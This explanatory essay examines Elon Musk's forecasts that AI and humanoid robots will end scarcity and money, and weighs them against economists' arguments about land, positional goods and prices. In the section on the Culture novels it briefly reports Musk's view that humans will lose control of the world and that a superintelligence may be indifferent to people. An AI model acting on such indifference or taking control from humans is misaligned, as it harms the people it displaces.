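# Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots will end scarcity and money

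## What Musk predicted and what the terms mean

In November 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, predicted that superintelligence and humanoid robots will together end scarcity, give everyone a high income and make the money system obsolete. He didn't say when any of this would happen. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape and hands, so that it can do physical work in places built for people.

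The first part of the prediction is that machines will make goods and services so plentiful that nobody has to go without. The second is that everyone will receive what Musk calls a "universal high income", enough for a high standard of living without having to work. The third is that money will disappear, along with the system of prices, wages, savings and debts that now determines who gets what. Any of these could come true without the others. An economy could produce an enormous amount and still leave most people poor, and a country where everyone is rich could still use money.

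Musk returned to the subject on 3 December 2026 at Tesla's annual shareholder meeting. According to a Chinese account of the meeting, 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026), he said that combining superintelligence with humanoid robots is the only path he can foresee to a good future, and that it could bring universal high income. Musk has a commercial interest in the forecast because Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, Optimus. He told the meeting that such robots might eventually bring in about 80% of the company's revenue.

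### The statements from 2024 to 2026

Musk was already using the phrase "universal high income" in 2024, when he spoke at Viva Technology, a yearly technology conference in Paris. He suggested that such an income would sustain a world in which nobody needs to work, and said there would be "no shortage of goods or services". Rogelberg (2025) points out in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional* that he did not explain how the income would work. He was more concerned with whether life would still have meaning once computers and robots do everything better than people, and tentatively answered that people might have a role in giving meaning to AI.

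At the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington in November 2025, Musk said that work will be optional within 10 to 20 years, something like playing sports or a video game. He compared having a job to growing vegetables, which is harder than buying them at the shop but which some people do because they enjoy it. He was vaguer about money. He cited Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, science fiction set in a society of superintelligent machines where money does not exist, and guessed that money "will stop being relevant" far enough in the future if AI and robotics keep improving. The headline of Rogelberg's article applies the 10 to 20 years to both work and money, but in the remarks she quotes, Musk gives that timetable only for work.

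A few weeks later, in remarks that Fortune (2025) reported in mid-December, he described money as a "database for labor allocation", in other words a record that steers people towards the jobs others will pay them to do. On this account, the database would have no purpose if machines could satisfy all human needs.

In January 2026 Musk extended his forecast to personal advice, saying that saving for retirement would become irrelevant. He argued that within five years even people without savings would get better medical care than anyone can get now, and that AI would remove any limit on the supply of goods, services and education (Fortune, 2026). That same month he told Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who hosts the podcast *Moonshots*, that Tesla's robots would outnumber human surgeons within the decade. Such advice is riskier than a general prediction because someone who stops saving at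 50 and still needs money at 67 cannot go back and save. In late October 2026, Pavithran reported in *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction* that Musk was still calling saving pointless.

Musk spoke with Diamandis again in a video clip that Diamandis posted in June 2026. He said robots will produce so many goods and services that they run out of things to do for people. He expected deflation, a general fall in prices, because output would grow faster than the supply of money. He had become very vague about the date, saying that money will lose its relevance "at some point in the future" (Fortune, 2026).

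By late July, Musk had attached a year to his prediction. He told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, in an interview that AI and robotics will produce such abundance by 2036 that money becomes irrelevant. Ramesh (2026) used the best-known sentence as a headline, *"Money won't matter in 2036" Elon Musk predicts*. In the passage that Fortune (2026) quoted in July, Musk argued that people want money only for the goods and services it buys, so money loses its purpose once machines supply more than anyone could consume. Kanchwala, in *'Money Won't Matter In 2036'*, adds that Musk again expected deflation, not inflation. An Argentine newspaper compiled a hundred of his statements from the interview, and El Economista's *Elon Musk anticipó el fin del dinero y del trabajo* includes his comments on China, Donald Trump and Europe as well as on robots and jobs.

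Musk used softer wording in September, saying that money might "not even matter" in the future. *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future* (Fore, 2026) reports this remark and his advice that young people study broadly so they know what to ask of AI and robots. But he still had a large number of machines in mind, and the headline of a report in the Emirati newspaper البيان, *«مليار روبوت خلال عقد».. ماسك يتخيل اقتصاداً لا يحتاج إلى المال* (2026), refers to a billion robots within a decade.

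At the end of that month Musk took part in an event on AI at the White House. He called an "age of abundance" the most likely outcome of advanced AI and again promised universal high income and better health care, as Kanchwala reports in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*. He also made a new claim, that jobs would evolve rather than disappear. Hilotin reports in *Elon Musk: AI could usher in an 'age of abundance' for everyone* that Musk argued AI would even raise the demand for human labour. When a reporter objected that superb medical care is less wonderful for a person without a job, Musk replied that "jobs are going to change" as they always have, according to the wording a Substack user, Sri (2026), posted about a day later. He gave the example of "computer", once the name of an occupation in which whole buildings of people did calculations by hand, and doubted that anyone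 longs to go back to it.

The example is an odd choice, since that occupation did disappear. Employment in general survived because people who would once have done sums for a living found other work that employers would pay for. Whether that can happen again depends on whether people will still do anything better or more cheaply than machines, and within a month Musk was denying that they would.

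Several reports of his remarks appeared between 20 and 26 October. iProfesional's *Elon Musk pronostica el fin del dinero* (2026) quotes him as saying that there will be nothing humans can do better than AI. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 gives a fuller account of his conversation with the biographer Walter Isaacson in *马斯克：人类在ASI面前是黑猩猩*. It reports Musk's estimate that superintelligence confined to computers would raise the world's output by only 20% to 30%, whereas robots that can handle physical things and draw on the resources of space could make the economy a million times larger. The site concludes that the exchange of work for pay would then break down altogether. It also says all this is 5 to 10 years away, but gives that figure in its own narration, not in a quotation from Musk.

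The table sets the main statements side by side.

| Date and occasion | Timetable | Money and income | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Viva Technology | None reported | Universal high income | Not necessary |
| November 2025, US-Saudi Investment Forum | 10 to 20 years for work, open-ended for money | Money stops being relevant | Optional |
| January 2026, advice on saving | Five years for better medical care | Retirement savings irrelevant | – |
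| June 2026, clip with Diamandis | "at some point in the future" | Money irrelevant, prices fall | Robots run out of things to do for people |
| July 2026, *The Economist* | 2036 | Money "won't matter" | – |
| September 2026, White House | None reported | Universal high income | Jobs change but do not disappear |
| October 2026, conversation with Isaacson | None in Musk's quoted words | Bank balances worthless, by the site's account | Paid work ends |
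| November 2026 | None | Universal high income, money system obsolete | Not needed for an income |
| December 2026, Tesla meeting | None reported for high income | Universal high income possible | – |

Musk gave no date for his prediction about money in November 2025 or June 2026. He gave one about six weeks later, in July, but had dropped it by November 2026. Only the July version can be checked on a set date. The November 2026 version could stay unfulfilled for a century without being wrong, so the interesting questions about it are whether the end state is possible and what would have to happen first.

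Musk has said both that work will be optional and that jobs will change, and the two claims do not fit together easily. If work is optional, people may still do it, as they still grow vegetables, but nobody depends on a wage, whereas most people still would if jobs only changed. Musk may well mean that jobs will change for some years and that paid work will then fade out, though his reported answer at the White House did not include that second step.

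### The terms

In economics, "scarcity" means that people want more of something than is available, so using it one way means giving up another use. If a family has one car and one parent drives it to a football match, the other cannot take it to the supermarket at the same time.

Goods can be scarce in this sense even when shelves are full. A supermarket may hardly ever run out of bread, but bread is still scarce because the flour, the oven and the baker's time could have been used for something else. The price of a loaf makes customers take account of those other uses. So when Musk said in 2024 that there would be no shortage, he was promising less than an end to scarcity. Shops in rich countries already come close to having no shortages of most everyday goods. Ending scarcity would mean reaching what writers call post-scarcity, a hypothetical state in which most goods and services are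 so plentiful that nobody has to be refused them. Restaurant tap water is a familiar example, since waiters refill glasses without charging for it or deciding who needs it most.

In the usual textbook account, money has three functions. It is a means of exchange, so a piano teacher can buy bread from a baker who doesn't want piano lessons. It is a unit of account, meaning a common measure for prices and debts, which lets a diner compare the price of the soup with that of the steak and a bank record what a homeowner owes. It is also a store of value, so a worker can save part of each month's pay and expect to buy something with it years later.

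Different currencies can do these jobs. Where inflation is very high, people often pay for lunch in the local currency but set rents and keep their savings in dollars. Musk's statements concern different jobs. His advice about retirement is about the store of value. His "database for labor allocation" is mostly about wages, meaning prices for work and the payments that follow from them. BFM.ru's *Илон Маск: в будущем деньги будут неактуальны* (2026) reports an October remark about the unit of account, in which Musk said that currency will give way to physical measures such as power and energy. It adds that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disagreed. The money system would be fully obsolete only if all three jobs vanished or passed to something that is not money.

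A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, without conditions, that usually aims to cover basic needs. For example, a government might pay every adult $1,000 a month to spend as they like. Altman has advocated a universal basic income. Musk's universal high income would also go to everyone, but it would have to be large enough to give a person who never works the sort of life that a successful surgeon has now, with a comfortable house, excellent medical care and long holidays. A basic income can exist in an economy where most people still earn wages, but an income that makes wages unnecessary for everyone requires something other than human work to produce nearly all of what people consume.

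Musk names two technologies, superintelligent AI and humanoid robots. A superintelligence would give better legal advice than the best lawyer and a better diagnosis than the best doctor, and could also plan a kitchen renovation. A pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic but is not superintelligent, because it can do nothing else. To lift out the old kitchen sink, a superintelligence would need a body, and a humanoid one would suit existing homes and workplaces. A washing machine can only wash clothes, while a humanoid robot of the kind Musk has in mind would pick them up off the bedroom floor, carry them downstairs, load the machine and fold them afterwards.

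### Two readings of "money won't matter"

Musk's sentence can mean either that money will matter less to people or that society will stop using it. On the first reading, everyone will be like a rich person who buys a pint of milk without looking at the price. Money does not matter to that person, at least when buying milk, but the shop still charges for it, the dairy still pays for cattle feed, and both keep their books in dollars or pounds. On the second reading, the shop and the dairy will do without prices and payments.

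These forecasts are very different, and a society might fully reach the first without coming near the second. The first would require only that everyone could afford all they ordinarily want. Researchers could look for signs of it in household budgets or ask people whether they worry about bills. The second would require every firm, court and government to find another way of deciding what to produce, who receives it and who owes what to whom.

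Musk's wording shifts between the two readings. In his December 2025 remarks about labour allocation, he said that money would be "no longer necessary", which fits the second reading, and in the next sentence that its relevance "declines dramatically", which fits the first. The Culture novels, where there is no money, fit the second. *ИИ без гроша в кармане* (2026), an October report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, describes the traditional financial system as losing its meaning in an age of abundance, which also fits the second. Musk's September remark that money might not even matter could fit either.

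People who repeat his claims shift between meanings in the same way. *Kan AI utmana pengars betydelse?* (Gudmundsson, 2026), a Swedish article that draws on a text from Lund University, reports that Musk said money will no longer play any major role in 2036, which implies that money will still exist. The caption under the article's top picture says that money may be meaningless by that year.

It is less clear whether his idea that energy will replace currency would mean the end of money. If engineers only used kilowatt-hours to measure the energy needed to build a house, energy would serve only as a unit of account. But if each person had a balance of kilowatt-hours to spend as they liked, and could give some to a neighbour in return for a painting, those balances would also be a means of exchange. They would be a store of value too for anyone who saved some for the next year. Society would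 then have replaced one form of money with another, and the prediction that money will disappear would be false even if the dollar were gone.

The November 2026 prediction requires the second, stronger reading because it includes the money system becoming obsolete. This seems to conflict with its prediction of a universal high income, since an income is ordinarily a sum of money. If people receive that income in dollars and spend it in shops, money still serves all three of its functions. The two claims are compatible if the income is paid in money only until money falls out of use, or if "income" loosely means what people can consume, whether or not they pay for it. Musk has not said which he means. For the first, he has to show that someone would pay the income, and for the second, that goods would be plentiful enough for people to take what they want without leaving others short.

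## The case that AI and robots will make money unnecessary

Musk has made this case in pieces, in interviews with different people. In its strongest form it has six premises:

1. AI will do all the thinking that production requires, from designing a product to planning its delivery (technology).
2. Robots will do all the physical work (technology).
3. Robots will also dig up the materials and build the power plants, the factories and more robots, so a lack of workers will no longer limit output (technology).
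4. People can consume only so much, and output will pass that point (partly technology, partly human wants).
5. People want money only for the goods and services it buys (human wants).
6. Whoever controls the machines will let everyone have the output without paying (institutions).

If all six premises hold, nobody has any use for money. Musk has argued for the first five but not the one about payment, and the conclusion does not follow without it. The owner of a warehouse holding more bread than a town can eat can still refuse to give it away. Musk comes closest to addressing this in The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, where he proposes that governments "issue people cheques", but this would still be a payment of money.

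The argument depends mostly on the idea that robots will build robots. The price of a wooden chair, for example, includes wages from every stage of production. The shop pays a factory, which pays its carpenters and buys planks from a sawmill, which pays its own staff and a forestry company. Each business also buys machines, whose makers have wages to pay too. If robots did all this work, including making and repairing robots, there would be no wages to pay, and the price would cover only land, raw materials, energy and whatever profit the owners could get.

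Musk described such a closed loop to the Indian investor and podcaster Nikhil Kamath in November 2025, according to a transcript by Singju Post. AI and robots would mine resources and make chips and solar panels, then use them to make more AI and robots. Once they "complete that cycle", he said, they decouple from the monetary system. If each robot built one copy of itself a year and nothing else ran short, a thousand robots would become about a million in ten years. The show notes for Musk's interview on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe cofounder John Collison, refer to humanoid robots as an "infinite money glitch", a gaming term for a bug that gives a player endless coins.

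The joke describes the robots' owner better than it describes a world without money. A company whose robots make everything it needs no longer has to buy supplies, but people who own no robots still have to get food and furniture from that company somehow.

### Money as a record of who works on what

The phrase "database for labor allocation" also comes from the conversation with Kamath, but Musk has had the underlying idea for a long time. In 1999 he started X.com, an online finance company that became part of PayPal. He told Kamath that banks keep their records in many slow, insecure databases, and that he had wanted a single fast one.

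On this view, a bank balance is a number that lets its holder get other people to do things. When a homeowner pays an electrician $400 for a day's work, the homeowner's balance falls, the electrician's rises, and the electrician spends the day on that house instead of another. If a robot could do the wiring, the homeowner would not need to attract an electrician and would have no reason to pay. Musk gives the example of a person stranded on a desert island with a trillion dollars. "You just allocate yourself," he said, and the money is useless because there is no one else's labour to allocate.

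Musk's conclusion was more tentative than the published version suggests. *Bad luck, six-figure earners* (Royle, 2025) quotes him as saying "no longer necessary", but in the transcript he breaks off before "necessary" and adds that he isn't sure we will have money.

The island example is weaker than it looks, because the island lacks shops as well as people. A castaway with cash and a stocked vending machine would find the cash useful even with nobody else there. Musk is right that money directs labour, but it also determines who gets things that labour cannot supply, such as a plot by the sea. Royle asks what would decide who gets the larger home in the better location without money.

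### How much people can consume

Musk argues that human consumption has a limit. People can eat only so much, he told Kamath, so at some point machines will have done everything that humans can think of and will go on to do things for other machines. Kamath supported this with the Austrian school of economics' view that each further unit of a good is worth less to its owner than the one before, and Musk agreed that nobody wants ten marshmallows.

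That argument is persuasive for marshmallows but less so for goods in general, because someone who has had enough sweets may still want a piano, a month in Japan, or things nobody has invented yet.

In March 2026, Musk spoke at the Abundance Summit, the conference of Peter Diamandis, the podcast host who posted the June clip. According to Wallstreetcn's *Elon Musk's latest interview* (2026), Musk suggested that an economy a thousand times larger than today's might already have met every material need people can think of. He also called tenfold growth in about ten years a fairly conservative prediction, provided there is no third world war.

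These two figures are hard to reconcile with his later claim that money will be irrelevant by 2036. Tenfold growth would bring world output to roughly $150,000 a year per person, well above the present average in the United States, but the economy would still be only a hundredth of the size he had in mind when he spoke of satisfying every need. Americans who earn $150,000 today are comfortable, but they still use money. Musk didn't say that a thousandfold increase was the minimum, so people's wants might be satisfied sooner. But he has also forecast slower growth. 华尔街见闻 lists a prediction that the world economy might double in five to seven years, which would make it about three or four times as large after ten.

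Musk's account of his own fortune counts against the premise that people want money only for what it buys. He told Walter Isaacson that someone whose wealth grows from $1 billion to $10 billion doesn't consume ten times as much, which supports the idea that consumption has a limit. But *马斯克最新访谈* (钛媒体, 2026) reports that in the same conversation he said he keeps his shares in Tesla and SpaceX to have enough votes to stop investors who want quick profits from taking over long, risky projects such as the settlement of Mars. Shares aren't money, but he could sell them for money. He keeps them for the power to decide what thousands of people and machines will build, and no quantity of consumer goods would replace that power.

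### The figures from the Isaacson conversation

The conversation came out on Isaacson's podcast, *The Builders*, on 20 October 2026, but *Elon Musk immagina un futuro senza denaro tradizionale* (Cammarota, 2026) dates the recording to 6 August. So Musk said that machines would do everything better than people before he assured the audience at the White House event in September that jobs would merely change.

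In the conversation, he argued that AI needs bodies. Dolphins and whales are intelligent, he said, but having no hands limits what they can do. He put the 20% to 30% gain from digital superintelligence alone at about $30 trillion a year. For the million-fold economy, he imagined robots building a mass driver on the Moon, an electromagnetic track that would launch cargo without a rocket.

The smaller figures are consistent with each other, since $30 trillion is a quarter of a world economy of about $120 trillion. They are also modest, because at 3% growth a year the world economy gains 25% in about eight years without any superintelligence. On Musk's estimate, AI without robots would not come close to ending scarcity, so his case depends on the robots.

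All these numbers come from Chinese translations of the conversation. Allen (2026), in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*, quotes it in English, but on the US national debt, which Musk thinks only AI and robots can solve. The numbers are fairly secure because the translations agree on them, but the exact phrases are not, and the translations also differ on who said what. In 华尔街见闻's version, Musk says that digital superintelligence would add "at most" 20% to 30%, while 钛媒体 has "roughly". In 钛媒体's version, Musk says that AI in the physical world will matter 10 to 100 times as much as purely digital AI. In the version by another Chinese site, 虎嗅网 (2026), in *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能*, Isaacson says this and asks Musk for his opinion.

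The factor of 10 to 100, whoever proposed it, would turn a gain of 20% to 30% into one of between 2 and 30 times today's output. That would be an enormous change, but still tens of thousands of times smaller than a million-fold increase. The rest of the forecast growth depends on space. Musk's argument about money doesn't need most of that growth, because he expects people to run out of wants long before the economy has grown a million times.

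### Falling prices

Musk expects a period of deflation after goods become plentiful and before money disappears. In the conversation with Kamath, he guessed that output would start to grow faster than the money supply within about three years, or by the end of 2028, which makes this one of the few parts of his argument that can be checked soon.

Money would lose its use only if prices fell so low that charging was no longer worth the trouble, as with tap water in a restaurant. A smaller fall in prices would make each dollar buy more, which is a reason to hold dollars.

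At the Abundance Summit, Diamandis added a reason to expect prices to fall as costs do. He said many people will start companies with the new technology, and competition between them will push prices down faster and faster. Musk's argument needs a reason like this, because a company with cheap robots and no rivals could keep charging the old price and take the savings as profit.

Diamandis calls it "demonetization" when a product that people used to pay for becomes free or nearly free. He and the journalist Steven Kotler use photography as their example in *Bold* (2015). Every picture taken with a film camera cost money for film and developing, so a family might come home from a holiday with 36 photographs. Now that another picture on a phone costs practically nothing, parents take 200 at a birthday party and delete most of them without thinking about the price. Musk expects people to behave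 this way with everything, as they already do with photographs.

But the phone itself may have cost $800, and a wedding photographer still charges for the day. The price that fell almost to zero was that of an extra digital copy. An extra chair still takes a few more kilos of wood, however little the robot carpenter costs. Photography shows that competition and technology can push a price nearly to zero, and that this is easiest when a copy uses hardly any material.

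Others in the technology industry share Musk's expectations about machines but not his conclusion about money. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, thinks that AI will do most jobs better, faster and more cheaply than people and greatly reduce the need for human labour. Royle reports that Khosla's remedy is a universal basic income, so Khosla expects people to keep paying for things.

### Wattage and tonnage

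Musk doesn't think everything will become unlimited. At the Abundance Summit he said that future AI will not use human currency and will care only about "wattage and tonnage", meaning how much power it has and how much matter it can use. Just before this, Wallstreetcn's English text has "energy and quality", evidently a mistranslation of "energy and mass", because the Chinese word for mass also means quality.

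The remark makes sense as a description of what would limit an economy run by machines. Even with no wages to pay and no shortage of skill, a robot factory could make only as many robots as its electricity and metal allowed. Musk had acknowledged this to Kamath, saying that a government cannot pass a law and suddenly have a lot of energy. He answers that the Sun gives off vastly more energy than people now use, so the limit is very distant.

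Musk also told Kamath that energy would probably become the "de facto currency". Kamath objected that if satellites can gather more solar power than anyone could use, energy will be free and so can't store wealth. Musk replied that people can't really store wealth anyway and can only accumulate numbers in a database.

That reply does not remove the difficulty, because nobody will accept energy as payment if everyone can have as much as they like. If energy is scarce enough for people to accept it, neither scarcity nor money has ended. A watt is also a rate of flow, like litres per minute, so nobody can save one for later. People could save and trade promises of future electricity instead, but those promises would be a form of money.

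Measuring in both wattage and tonnage raises another problem, because an AI would need a way to compare them. Suppose it has to choose between two bridge designs, one of which uses ten tonnes less steel but takes more electricity to build. The AI has to know how much electricity a tonne of steel is worth, and that exchange rate is a price. It might use such prices internally without anyone paying anything, so this does not prove that money would survive. But if physical units replaced dollars, something would still have to do much of what prices do now.

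### The society in the Culture novels

Musk's model for a world without money is the Culture, a civilisation in a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks that began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. Its people have no wages, rents or bills. They ask for a meal, a house or a trip to another star, and machines provide it. They study, throw parties, play games and take up dangerous sports, and the few who work do so because they like the job.

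Superintelligent machines called Minds run the ships and the artificial worlds. Banks gives them practically unlimited energy and materials, and they can work out what billions of people want without using prices. They are also fond of humans and go to great trouble to keep them happy. Nobody owns the Minds, so nobody can charge for what they make. Rogelberg notes that Banks called himself a socialist, and the lack of owners is as important to his imagined society as the technology. Musk's robots, by contrast, would at first belong to companies such as Tesla.

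Musk does not expect real machines to be so devoted. He told *The Economist* in July that humans will no longer be in charge of the world in ten years (Novak, 2026, *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*). He told Isaacson that a superintelligence probably won't care about people and will treat them much as people treat chimpanzees, which they leave alone in the forest. That is very different from granting people's every wish. He hopes developers can make AI curious, because a curious AI would want to help humanity along to see what becomes of it. At the Abundance Summit, he put the chance of a very good future at about 80% or more.

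Some things are scarce even in the Culture. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a famous composer is to conduct his new symphony, and far more people want to attend than the venue can hold. They trade favours for tickets, agreeing to dinners and even camping trips with people they can't stand, and one character remarks that they have practically reinvented money.

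## The case that scarcity and money will remain

Economists who doubt Musk's prediction expect some kinds of scarcity to remain common however good machines become. The Culture, for example, can build as many concert halls as it likes, but its famous composer can conduct the first performance of his symphony only once. Because scarcity can exist without money, these economists must show separately that some things will stay scarce and that people will use money to share them out.

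### Scarcity means having to choose

Lionel Robbins's *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) defined economics as the study of human behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". This is still the most widely used definition of the subject, according to *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance* (Howson, 2020).

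Robbins started from a person living alone who can spend the day making things or resting. This person wants more of both but can't use the same hour twice, and so has to choose. Manna from heaven may have been scarce, Robbins wrote, but if people could neither trade it nor save it, they had no decision to make about it. Air has countless uses, but he called it a "free" good because there is so much of it that one person's breathing leaves enough for everyone else.

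Making one good plentiful therefore does not end scarcity. If robots made bread free, a family that used to spend $40 a week on it could put the money towards a piano lesson or a day at the zoo, but perhaps not both. If lessons and zoos were free as well, the family would still have only one Saturday a week to spend on them. Robbins gave the example of someone who would like to be both a philosopher and a mathematician but can't learn fast enough to master both in one lifetime.

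Scarcity would end only if people could have everything they wanted without giving anything up. Robbins thought there might be creatures with so few wants that all goods are free to them, but he didn't think humans were like that. Musk's claim that human consumption has a limit would therefore support his prediction only if the limit applied to free time and seaside land as well as to things like food.

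None of this shows that money will last. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, has to choose between digging potatoes and talking to his parrot, but he doesn't need money to make that choice. Robbins treated exchange as secondary to scarcity. The best-known argument for prices is about knowledge.

### Prices and scattered knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that nobody can know everything needed to use an economy's resources well. A shipper knows which cargo ship is about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows which flat came free this morning. Much of this knowledge is out of date within days. Official statistics can't capture it, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in quality and place.

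Hayek used tin as an example. If a mine closes, the price of tin rises, and everyone who uses it has a reason to use less. A soup company that has never heard of the mine might start selling some of its soup in cartons. Carton makers then need more cardboard, which raises its price too, and other firms look for other packaging. Thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though hardly any of them know what happened. It doesn't matter to them whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for tin, since either way there is less for everyone else.

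Hayek's argument matters less as things become plentiful. If tin were as plentiful as air, wasting it would harm nobody, and the soup company wouldn't need to know what was happening at the mines. The argument supports prices only for things that stay scarce, so its strength against Musk's prediction depends on how much stays scarce.

Hayek also argued that even a single mind with all the facts would need a number for each scarce resource, showing its worth relative to the others. But that mind could use the numbers in its own calculations without anyone making payments, like the AI that compares two bridge designs. Hayek's case for real payments depends on knowledge being scattered among many people, and a superintelligence might change that.

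### What stays limited when robots are cheap

Fredrik NG Andersson, an economist at Lund University in Sweden, assessed Musk's forecast in the autumn of 2026 in *Musk, Marx and a future without money*, an article from the university's school of economics and management. He calls the idea worth taking seriously but finds the ten-year timetable much easier to question. He agrees with Musk that money is largely a response to scarcity, and that people would not need it to limit their consumption if technology reduced scarcity radically enough. But he doubts that technology can go that far. As long as several people want the same things and there aren't enough for everyone, he says, "someone has to decide who gets to use them".

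His clearest example is land. Robots might build millions of homes, he says, but they cannot create unlimited land in central Stockholm, London or New York. They could copy a Stockholm flat exactly in a forest 300 kilometres to the north, but its owner would no longer be ten minutes' walk from the opera. Building upwards helps, since a ten-storey block can put ten households on a plot that used to hold one, but it may block the neighbours' view.

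Andersson also lists energy and materials, Musk's own "wattage and tonnage". These mainly limit how large the economy can become, and engineers can raise those limits, whereas nobody can add land to central Stockholm. The Swedish version of his assessment by Gudmundsson adds things that no technology can multiply, such as a Van Gogh or a particular vintage of wine. A robot might paint a copy indistinguishable from the original, which would satisfy someone who wants to look at the picture but not someone who wants the canvas Van Gogh touched.

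Andersson also expects people's time and attention to stay limited, even if AI makes many services almost free. A child in a school play wants a parent in the audience, and a robot is no substitute. In *What will be scarce?*, the Chicago economist Alex Imas bases a forecast on this sort of preference, arguing that scarcity will move rather than end.

Imas starts from farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. As food got cheaper and incomes rose, Americans spent a growing share of their money on other things. He expects that when AI makes manufactured goods and routine services cheap, people will likewise spend more on what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services that buyers value partly because a human provides them, such as teaching, nursing and therapy. Richer Americans already spend a larger share of their money on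 some services of this kind. In 2022 the top fifth of households by income spent 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth, but the gap was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

He also cites Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff in its cafés, then decided that this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas. This is weak evidence about the world Musk describes, because no café has yet offered a machine that is as good company as a barista. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Imas whether people serving other people could ever be a big part of an economy in which machines can do anything physical that humans can. If not, the relational sector won't provide many jobs. It could still preserve a use for money, because a piano teacher who wants something in return for a lesson needs some way to get it, even if most people never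 take lessons.

A positional good is one whose value depends on others not having it, such as the best view or the highest rank. The idea comes from the economist Fred Hirsch, who argued that no amount of growth can satisfy people's desires for distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership. He made this argument in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. If every employee in a firm became chief executive, for example, the title would no longer distinguish anyone.

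Hirsch's own category was somewhat wider. In a passage that his son Donald quotes in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*, it includes anything that is scarce "in some absolute or socially imposed sense" and anything that crowding spoils. A quiet beach belongs in it even if its visitors don't care about status, because the beach stops being quiet when everyone comes. Hirsch contrasted this positional economy with the material economy, where producers can keep increasing supply by using more materials or using them better. Musk's robots would transform the material economy but leave much of the positional economy as it is.

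Imas has some experimental evidence that people want things partly because others can't have them. He and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group couldn't get it. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. With Graelin Mandel, Imas then asked people to bid for art prints. People valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, but an AI-generated print only 21% more, apparently because they felt that an AI could always make another. These experiments show that people do want exclusive things, but bids for single products can't show how much of its income a very rich society would spend on them.

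Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth*, agrees with Hirsch that there will never be enough holiday homes in the Hamptons or places at Harvard for everyone, but finds his book needlessly gloomy. Hirsch also expected people to spend a growing share of their money on status as they became richer. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, disputes this. Someone who has plenty of ordinary goods gains little from more of them, which is a reason to buy status instead. But when everyone does this, the price of status rises, which may deter people more than their wealth encourages them. This argument weakens the prediction that rich societies will become obsessed with rank, but not the claim that some goods will remain scarce.

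### A hundred homes for a thousand households

Suppose 1,000 households each want a home on a stretch of coast that has room for only 100, and robots will build the homes at no cost. 900 households will still go without. The community has at least four ways to decide which households get a home.

| Method | Who gets a home | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The 100 households that offer most | Money or something like it, someone entitled to collect it, and other scarce things to spend it on |
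| Lottery | A random 100 | A list of who may enter, a draw that people trust, and a rule about swapping or selling |
| Queue | The 100 that joined first | A reliable record of who joined when, and a rule about when residents must leave |
| Official decision | The 100 that best fit the criteria | Agreed criteria, truthful information about each household, and a way to appeal |

If the homes have a price, the rent might rise to perhaps $30,000 a year, at which point only 100 households still want one. Each of them gives up $30,000 worth of other things a year, so the homes go to households that want them very much or have a lot of money. If everyone lived on the same universal high income and had no other wealth, the homes would go to the households that wanted them most.

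But prices can allocate a scarce good only if money also buys something else. If seaside homes were the only thing that wasn't free, every household would bid all its money for one, since it would have no other use for the money. If 1,000 households had equal incomes and savings, their bids would be identical, and the community would have to draw lots anyway. If concert tickets were scarce too, music lovers would bid less for seaside homes. Money is therefore most useful when many things remain scarce, and a society with only one or two scarce goods could probably manage without it.

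If a lottery allocates 100 seaside homes among 1,000 households, each household has a one in ten chance. Suppose 100 of the households sail every weekend and the other 900 would just enjoy the view. On average, only ten of the sailing households would win, and the other 90 homes would go to people who care less about the sea. A winner who doesn't sail and a sailor who lost could both gain from a swap, but the sailor would have to offer something in return, as the Culture's concertgoers offer dinners and camping trips for tickets. If the rules allow such deals, people will be paying for homes again, and if the rules forbid them, somebody has to enforce the ban.

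A queue favours whoever heard about the homes first, and it can be slow. If households stay for 20 years on average, five homes come free each year and the last of the 900 waiting households gets one after 180 years. The community could instead give each household about five weeks a year by the sea, but most would want the same weeks in August.

Officials could give priority to those in need, such as people with lung disease. But every applicant would have a reason to exaggerate, and cheap robots wouldn't make it any easier to find out who really needs sea air.

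The robots could also build ten-storey blocks and house all 1,000 households by the sea. People who only want a view would benefit, but those who wanted a quiet beach would share it with ten times as many neighbours. This is what Hirsch meant by crowding.

In his reflections on his father's book, Donald Hirsch discusses a mixed method in which everyone gets an equal number of vouchers and may trade them. His examples are road space and permits to emit carbon. On this coast, each household might receive one voucher a year and need ten to live in a home there for a year. Hirsch notes that poorer people would probably sell their vouchers because they would still lack ordinary goods, and he isn't sure whether this matters. If robots supplied all ordinary goods for free, people would no longer have that reason to sell, and the method would be fairer. But a voucher that people can trade, and perhaps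 save for next year, is close to money.

### Which functions of money would lapse

Money would disappear only if goods became free, not just cheap. If a loaf of bread cost one cent, a family would hardly notice the price, but a company that wanted to turn a billion loaves into fuel would still owe $10 million and might reconsider. If loaves were free, only a rule would stop the company. Something can also be free to the person who uses it but still cost someone else money, as when a child borrows a book that the library had to buy.

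People might one day stop paying for bread, furniture and an AI's medical advice, but they would still pay for a flat near the opera or a lesson from a human piano teacher. Even if they went weeks without paying for anything, they would keep an account for when they had to.

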